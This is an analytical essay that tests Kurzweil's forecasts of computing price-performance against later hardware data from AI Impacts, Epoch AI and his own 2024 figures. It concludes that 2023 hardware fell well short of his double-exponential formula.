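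According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 5.9. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the 1.5-year average for Kurzweil's curve over the same period. The narrow range describes only the uncertainty in the average growth rate. The rate itself varied, slowing in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovering to tenfold every 3.5 years.

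Nordhaus had found a similar slowdown even in the draft that relied on Moravec's list, so shared sources don't fully explain the agreement. The slowdown counts against every model the Santa Fe group fitted, since none of them allows growth to slow and then speed up again.

The roadmap's other result depends on how performance is measured. The number of floating-point operations per dollar (the arithmetic on decimal numbers that scientific programs use) grew tenfold only every 7.7 years, or doubled every 2.3 years. Over 59 years, the difference between this rate and the faster one would amount to a factor of about 750.

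Six years later, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber judged the trend in computations per dollar "still exponential". They could not find the sources behind the chart in Kurzweil's 2012 book or establish whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so they extended Koh and Magee's series with prices and ratings from hardware websites. They did not fit competing curves. They also noticed that Kurzweil and Tuomi had argued using different meanings of "exponential", with Tuomi using the word strictly and Kurzweil using it loosely.

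Their data can still provide some evidence about the curve's shape. The table compares doubling times calculated from AI Impacts' approximate readings of their chart with average doubling times from the double exponential that matches Kurzweil's stated rates.

| Period | Extended Koh–Magee data | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1892–1940 | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 1940–2000 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
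| 2000–2014 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The doubling time fell in both steps, as Kurzweil claims, but by a factor of 3.6 across the war and only 1.4 after 2000, whereas his curve implies 2.3 and 1.7. Most of the bend that led the Santa Fe group to reject the exponential probably comes from the difference between pre-war and post-war machines, where the data are weakest.

Progress in other kinds of hardware was already slowing. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that growth in memory capacity per dollar had slowed for both main memory and the faster memory used for cache. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011, and then stayed comparatively flat. The Santa Fe group, using data that ended in 2004, had found acceleration in six series, including storage per dollar.

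Even the computing figures for 2000 to 2014 are uncertain. The extended series rises about 3,000-fold in those years, while Coyle and Hampton's measured rates for processor throughput imply a gain of about 170-fold. One series follows consumer hardware and the other mostly server benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap. AI Impacts also noticed that the extended series appears to drop sharply in its last few years.

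## 2011 to 2026: Kurzweil's forecast compared with later hardware

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the law of accelerating returns might stop working. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves's objection applies even if the historical chart is accurate. They called Kurzweil's laws assertions about how past rates of progress predict future ones, and wrote that such laws "will work until they don't". They added that his wider forecasts get much of their exponential shape from assuming that the supply of computing power will keep growing.

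Allen and Greaves mainly disputed Kurzweil's timetable for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and doubted that scientists would understand the brain well enough by 2045 to produce that software. Of their objections, only the one about extrapolation concerns computations per dollar.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that the two men cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, while overall price-performance follows a steady path.

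The comparison between chip projects and gas molecules is weak. The molecules' deviations cancel out because there are an enormous number of them and they move almost independently, but chip projects share suppliers, factories and design methods, so one obstacle can slow them all at once. Averaging over many projects could explain why a trend looks smooth, but it gives no reason for the trend to continue.

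Kurzweil's second answer was that Allen had confused a single technology with the long trend. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no more, and as that limit approached, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm". Such pressure explains why people look for a successor, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one in time. The five technologies on his chart include only four changeovers to learn from.

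In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. But the processors that lead the later charts are still silicon integrated circuits. Their design changed from general-purpose processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and then to chips built specifically for neural networks. Hardware since 2011 can therefore show whether the trend continued within the fifth technology, but not yet whether it would continue through a move to a sixth.

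### Price-performance since 2000

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines makes a definite forecast for every later year:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time of Kurzweil's curve is 1.2 years in 2001, slightly longer than the one year he states in the text, and falls to 0.91 years by 2023.

Kurzweil's formula fitted the end of the twentieth century fairly well. AI Impacts estimates that computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years in the quarter century before its study, or doubled every 1.2 years. Growth was much slower between 2011 and 2017, when computing per dollar on the cheapest hardware for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every 3.0 to 4.8. At that pace, a dollar bought 2.4 to 4 times as much computing in 2017 as in 2011, whereas the formula gives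 a 60-fold gain.

GPUs in general did better than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, and every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Even these figures may overstate the gains from recent chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only every 4.1 years. Over ten years, peak speed would grow about 20 times and bandwidth only five times, so a program that spends much of its time waiting for data would gain less than the increase in peak speed.

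For a newer series, Epoch AI combined quarterly sales of 24 AI chips with their prices and weighted each chip by the money spent on it. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second half of the period alone almost exactly matches the pace Kurzweil forecast, but the result depends so much on the dates chosen that a longer comparison is needed. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, as about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, while Kurzweil's formula gives a gain of more than 700-fold over the same nine years.

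Coyle and Hampton found slower growth in conventional processors from 2005. When they also consider other chip types and cloud computing, they find that the overall cost of computation began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s.

Kurzweil's own figures are the most favorable to his forecast. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. These figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold gain over 18 years is a doubling every 16.1 months. His formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period, about 20 times the gain he reports.

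| Hardware | Period | Measured doubling time | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 32-bit hardware (AI Impacts) | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 1.0 year |
| GPUs in general (Epoch AI) | Up to Nvidia's H100 | 2.5 years | about 1.0 year |
| Machine-learning GPUs (Epoch AI) | Up to Nvidia's H100 | 2.1 years | about 1.0 year |
| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
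| Best machines (Kurzweil) | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

All the measured rates are slower than the rate the formula predicts. They differ from one another by more than a factor of three, partly because they are based on different hardware and types of operation.

### The chart that starts in 1939

A new chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book covers 1939 to 2023. It shows the best price-performance that any machine had achieved, in calculations per second per 2023 dollar. He gave the values at both ends in an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners. A German computer, evidently Zuse's second, managed 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, and a Google computer managed 130 billion. Bessemer's *AI escape velocity* quotes him as calling this a 20-quadrillion-fold increase, which is about right. It amounts to 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years.

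He has also given the gain as 75 quadrillion. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave that figure for a machine with 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, which would give only 19 quadrillion. In his 2024 TED talk, transcribed on The Singju Post, he mentioned a newer Nvidia chip that reached half a trillion, and dividing that by 0.000007 gives 71 quadrillion. The larger figure therefore belongs to a chip that came out after the chart ends. Using it hardly changes the average, which becomes one doubling every 1.5 years.

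The important change is that Kurzweil no longer describes the curve as bending upward. In 2001 he had presented that bend as a discovery. In the book's introduction he calls the new chart "a roughly straight line" and writes of long-term exponential growth. He called it "an absolutely straight line" on Science Friday, and told Bessemer that price-performance had increased by the same amount every year for 80 years. These statements describe ordinary exponential growth. He still writes that progress is accelerating, but computations per dollar cannot grow as a double exponential if their doubling time is constant.

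Leaving out the earlier machines removes part of the bend. Kurzweil says he kept to the era of programmable computers because those machines are easier to compare. That is sensible, since the ratings of the mechanical calculators are unreliable. But the calculators also showed the slowest growth on the old chart, and if Nordhaus is right about a break around 1944, a chart that begins in 1939 starts just before the fast period.

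However, cutting the early years would not by itself turn a double exponential into a straight line. Under the 2001 formula, the doubling time still falls from 2.5 years in 1939 to 0.91 years in 2023. Halfway between those dates, the formula's curve lies about 150-fold below a straight line joining its ends, a gap of roughly an eighth of the chart's height, which a reader would probably notice.

Kurzweil gives enough figures elsewhere in the book to check for a double exponential. He writes that a dollar bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing power by 2023 as in 1959, when researchers developed a program called the General Problem Solver. This figure and the gain since 2005 divide the record into three parts.

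| Period | Gain in Kurzweil's 2024 figures | Doubling time | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 12,000-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1959–2005 | 140 million-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

The doubling time rises and then falls, and over the whole record it changes much less than the 2001 formula requires. But this result depends heavily on the machine used for 1959. If that machine's price-performance were ten times lower, the three doubling times would be 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3 years, a slow, steady acceleration. An error of that size is quite possible for a computer from that period. The new figures therefore fit a straight line and a slight upward curve about equally well, but fit the 2001 formula badly.

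Kurzweil notes beside the chart that approximate figures for electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The rate of growth can't have been the same before 1939 as after it. If the chart's straight line from 1939, which doubles every 1.55 years, were extended back to 1900, price-performance would have risen 36 million-fold between 1900 and 1939. Kurzweil's own 2001 formula gives a rise of about 4,700-fold for those years, and Nordhaus found almost no rise.

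Kurzweil draws two further conclusions from the straight line. The first is that wars and other events don't affect the rate. A chart that begins in 1939 can't show this, because it leaves out the peacetime decades that Nordhaus and Moravec compared with the war years. The second is that nobody knew about the trend for its first 40 years, which would rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Knight measured the growth of computing per dollar in 1966, when the record was 27 years old, and published his results in a trade magazine. Kurzweil may be right that nobody had seen the whole line, but people in the industry knew that prices were falling fast.

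Neither shape supports Kurzweil's claim, also in the introduction, that in the early 2020s "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". An exponential has no such part, and Jurvetson's warning about apparent turning points applies here too.

### Jurvetson's versions

Steve Jurvetson has done more than anyone else to keep the original chart in circulation, and his updates still start in the 1890s. In *Transcending Moore's Law*, Jurvetson (2009) described a double exponential lasting more than a century, with price-performance doubling every year for the most recent 30 years. He explained that each dot represents the best machine of its day.

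The later updates show a change in who makes those machines. *Updating Moore's Law* (Jurvetson, 2016) reported that the seven newest points were all Nvidia GPUs, after three decades of conventional processors leading. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (Jurvetson, 2021) added Tesla's Dojo, a chip for training neural networks, and Google's equivalent chips, TPUs. By 2023 Jurvetson was writing that "thousands of invisible dots" lay below the frontier, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years.

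He presents these handoffs as further examples of a new technology continuing the old trend. They show that a slowdown in conventional processors need not slow computing as a whole. But a GPU is much less general than the processor it replaced on the chart. It reaches its rated speed only on problems that divide into thousands of similar calculations, so payroll software or a word processor would gain very little from running on one. The chart nonetheless shows the change as a continuous improvement in one quantity.

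Plotting the frontier also shows little about what most buyers get. According to Epoch AI's sales figures for the last quarter of 2025, the best value among the chips it highlights was Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar (the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each). The average dollar bought 1.4 trillion. Less than 3 percent of spending that quarter went to the TPU v6e, while nearly 80 percent went to two Nvidia chips that offered only 30 to 40 percent as much computing per dollar.

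A reader of Jurvetson (2016), *Moore's Law over 120 Years*, also questioned the dates on its chart, because a dot at 2008 on Kurzweil's graph seemed to sit at about 2004 on Jurvetson's. A reply reported that the historical points lined up when laid over the original, and the reader then posted a comparison to show the mismatch. At one doubling a year, a four-year difference equals a factor of 16 in computations per dollar.

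*The Moore's Law Update* (Jurvetson, 2024) extends the record to 128 years. Jurvetson's 2023 chart shows a gain of about 10^19 over 125 years, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^21 for the same period. The chart therefore ends roughly a hundredfold below Kurzweil's 2001 curve, even though it looks like a continuation of it.

### The forecast for 2023

In 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. That was his estimate of the human brain's capacity, reached by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. (Elsewhere in the essay he expected personal computers to get there by about 2020.) For 2023 itself, the formula gives

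10^(6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11) ≈ 1.1 × 10^16

calculations per second per $1,000. The best machine on his 2024 chart provided 130 billion per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 83. At the machine's price, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second would have cost about $154,000.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, which argues that Kurzweil's trend has continued essentially unabated, gives nearly the same figure, rating Nvidia's H100 at 1.29 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000. The trend can look intact despite an 83-fold shortfall because the formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, and the shortfall is only about a tenth of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

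Inflation accounts for part of the gap. Prices on Kurzweil's original list are in 1998 dollars, while the new chart uses 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 87 percent between those years, so $1,000 in 1998 equals roughly $1,870 in 2023. That sum would have bought 2.4 × 10^14 calculations per second, which cuts the gap from 83-fold to 44-fold.

The kind of calculation matters more. Both ratings probably count operations on 8-bit numbers, which take much less work than the 32-bit additions that many older machines performed. For 16-bit numbers, the post lists the H100 at half the speed, 6.47 × 10^13 per $1,000. Counting by bits, as Gray proposed, would count an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one and widen the gap fourfold.

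Discounting low-precision operations would be unfair to this forecast. Kurzweil stated in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed neural-network calculations, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. Modern AI chips specialize in these calculations, and 8-bit numbers are often precise enough for them. Counting these cheaper operations favors Kurzweil, but his forecast is still far too high.

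Chip makers' ratings need two further corrections. Manufacturers count the multiplication and addition for each neural network connection as two operations. Kurzweil counted the work of a connection as one calculation, so a strict comparison would halve the chips' ratings. The post's figure for the H100 is also about twice what Epoch AI's data imply for it at $30,000, probably because the figure includes a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros. That feature only helps networks with zeros in suitable places.

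Low precision can also make the frontier seem to jump. Kurzweil's two 2024 figures, 130 billion for the Google machine and half a trillion for the new Nvidia chip, suggest a nearly fourfold gain in about a year. If he meant a Blackwell chip, most of that gain may come from how he counted. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB200 version of Blackwell performs about 1.1 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. That equals about 130 billion 8-bit operations, the same as the Google machine, or 270 billion 4-bit operations. Counting the operations the chip skips because they involve zeros doubles the 4-bit figure to about half a trillion.

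### Renting, buying and the rest of the computer

The price of the Google machine is as uncertain as its speed. Google used its own chips and rented them to customers but until recently did not sell them, so anyone who wants a purchase price has to estimate one, as with the IBM 701 in the 1950s. A chip that rents for $1 an hour brings in $8,760 in a year of continuous use and $26,280 in three years. Using one year's rent as the price instead of three years' rent would triple the chip's computations per dollar.

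Epoch AI instead estimates what Google pays its manufacturing partners. It warns that this makes Google's chips look better than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit and the estimated costs of Google's chips don't. An outside customer who rents a chip from Google also pays for Google's profit, electricity and the building. The shortfall from the forecast would be larger than 44-fold if it were measured by what that customer can get for $1,000.

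The gap was roughly twice as large for a chip that companies could buy outright. At its 2023 price of $30,000, an H100 performed about 66 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar without the zero-skipping feature. After the inflation adjustment, the formula's figure is 87 times higher, or about 170 times higher if a multiplication and an addition count as one calculation. The $30,000 covers only the chip and its module, whereas Kurzweil's older entries were complete computers. Including the price of the server that an H100 needs to run would widen the gap further.

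Depending on these choices, hardware in 2023 fell short of the forecast by a factor of between 40 and 200. Kurzweil has always converted such errors into time, which makes his forecast look better. His formula predicted the inflation-adjusted level of the Google machine for late 2017 and the strictest rating of the H100 for late 2015. Hardware was therefore five to seven years late on a forecast made 22 years ahead, and few technology forecasts from 2001 have done as well.

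But the delay is growing. In Kurzweil's own 2024 figures, the best machine of 2005 was only about a factor of two below the formula. If calculations per dollar double every sixteen months, the delay grows by about four months each year. If they double every 1.7 years, it grows by nearly six. $1,000 in 1998 money would then buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031 at the faster rate or 2034 at the slower one, instead of 2023.

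In his Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, 1/20,000 of his 2001 estimate. That much computing power cost about $8 on the Google machine. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, or misspoken, but the change shows why a forecast about AI can come true on time even when the hardware forecast behind it does not. He also said that cloud computing doubles in speed every year for the same money, faster than the sixteen-month doubling in his book. Over a decade, doubling every year gives about 1,000-fold growth, while doubling every sixteen months gives about 180-fold.

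### More computing because of more money

News about AI hardware often gives the impression that computing is growing even faster than Kurzweil predicted. Total capacity is, but it depends on how much people spend as well as on what each dollar buys:

total computing sold = performance per dollar × dollars spent

In Epoch AI's table, quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose about 16-fold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew 40-fold, doubling about every six months. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for a quarter of that growth.

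An example in Kurzweil's 2024 book is easy to misread for this reason. He compares the PDP-1 of 1959, at about 100,000 operations per second, with a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine of 2023, at 26 billion billion. That is a 260 trillion-fold increase in speed, while his figure for the gain per dollar since 1959 is 1.6 trillion-fold. The A3 speed also looks far too high for one virtual machine. Each H100 chip in an A3 performs at most about 4 million billion 8-bit operations per second, so his figure would require about 6,500 of them and appears to describe a large cluster.

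Spending has a special place in Kurzweil's theory, because it supplies the second exponential. In the model he published in 2001, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending (N) multiplied by V. With a constant k, this gives

dV/dt = k × N × V

If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, V grows double-exponentially. (Kurzweil's written solution contains a slip, since its exponent rises with the square of time, but the equation does lead to the double exponential he wanted.)

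The equation also implies, though Kurzweil doesn't discuss it, that the growth rate of V, which is k × N, should rise in exact proportion to spending. A 16-fold increase in spending should have made price-performance grow 16 times as fast, but growth came nowhere near that rate between 2023 and 2025. This is a harsh test, since AI chips are only part of all computing and a new design takes years to reach the market.

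The growth rate in Kurzweil's fitted formula rises 3.4-fold per hundred years. By his equation, that would mean spending on computation grew by only 1.2 percent a year, more slowly than the US economy as a whole. If spending had grown by even 3 percent a year, the growth rate of price-performance would have risen 19-fold over the century, and the curve would bend far more sharply than any of the data do.
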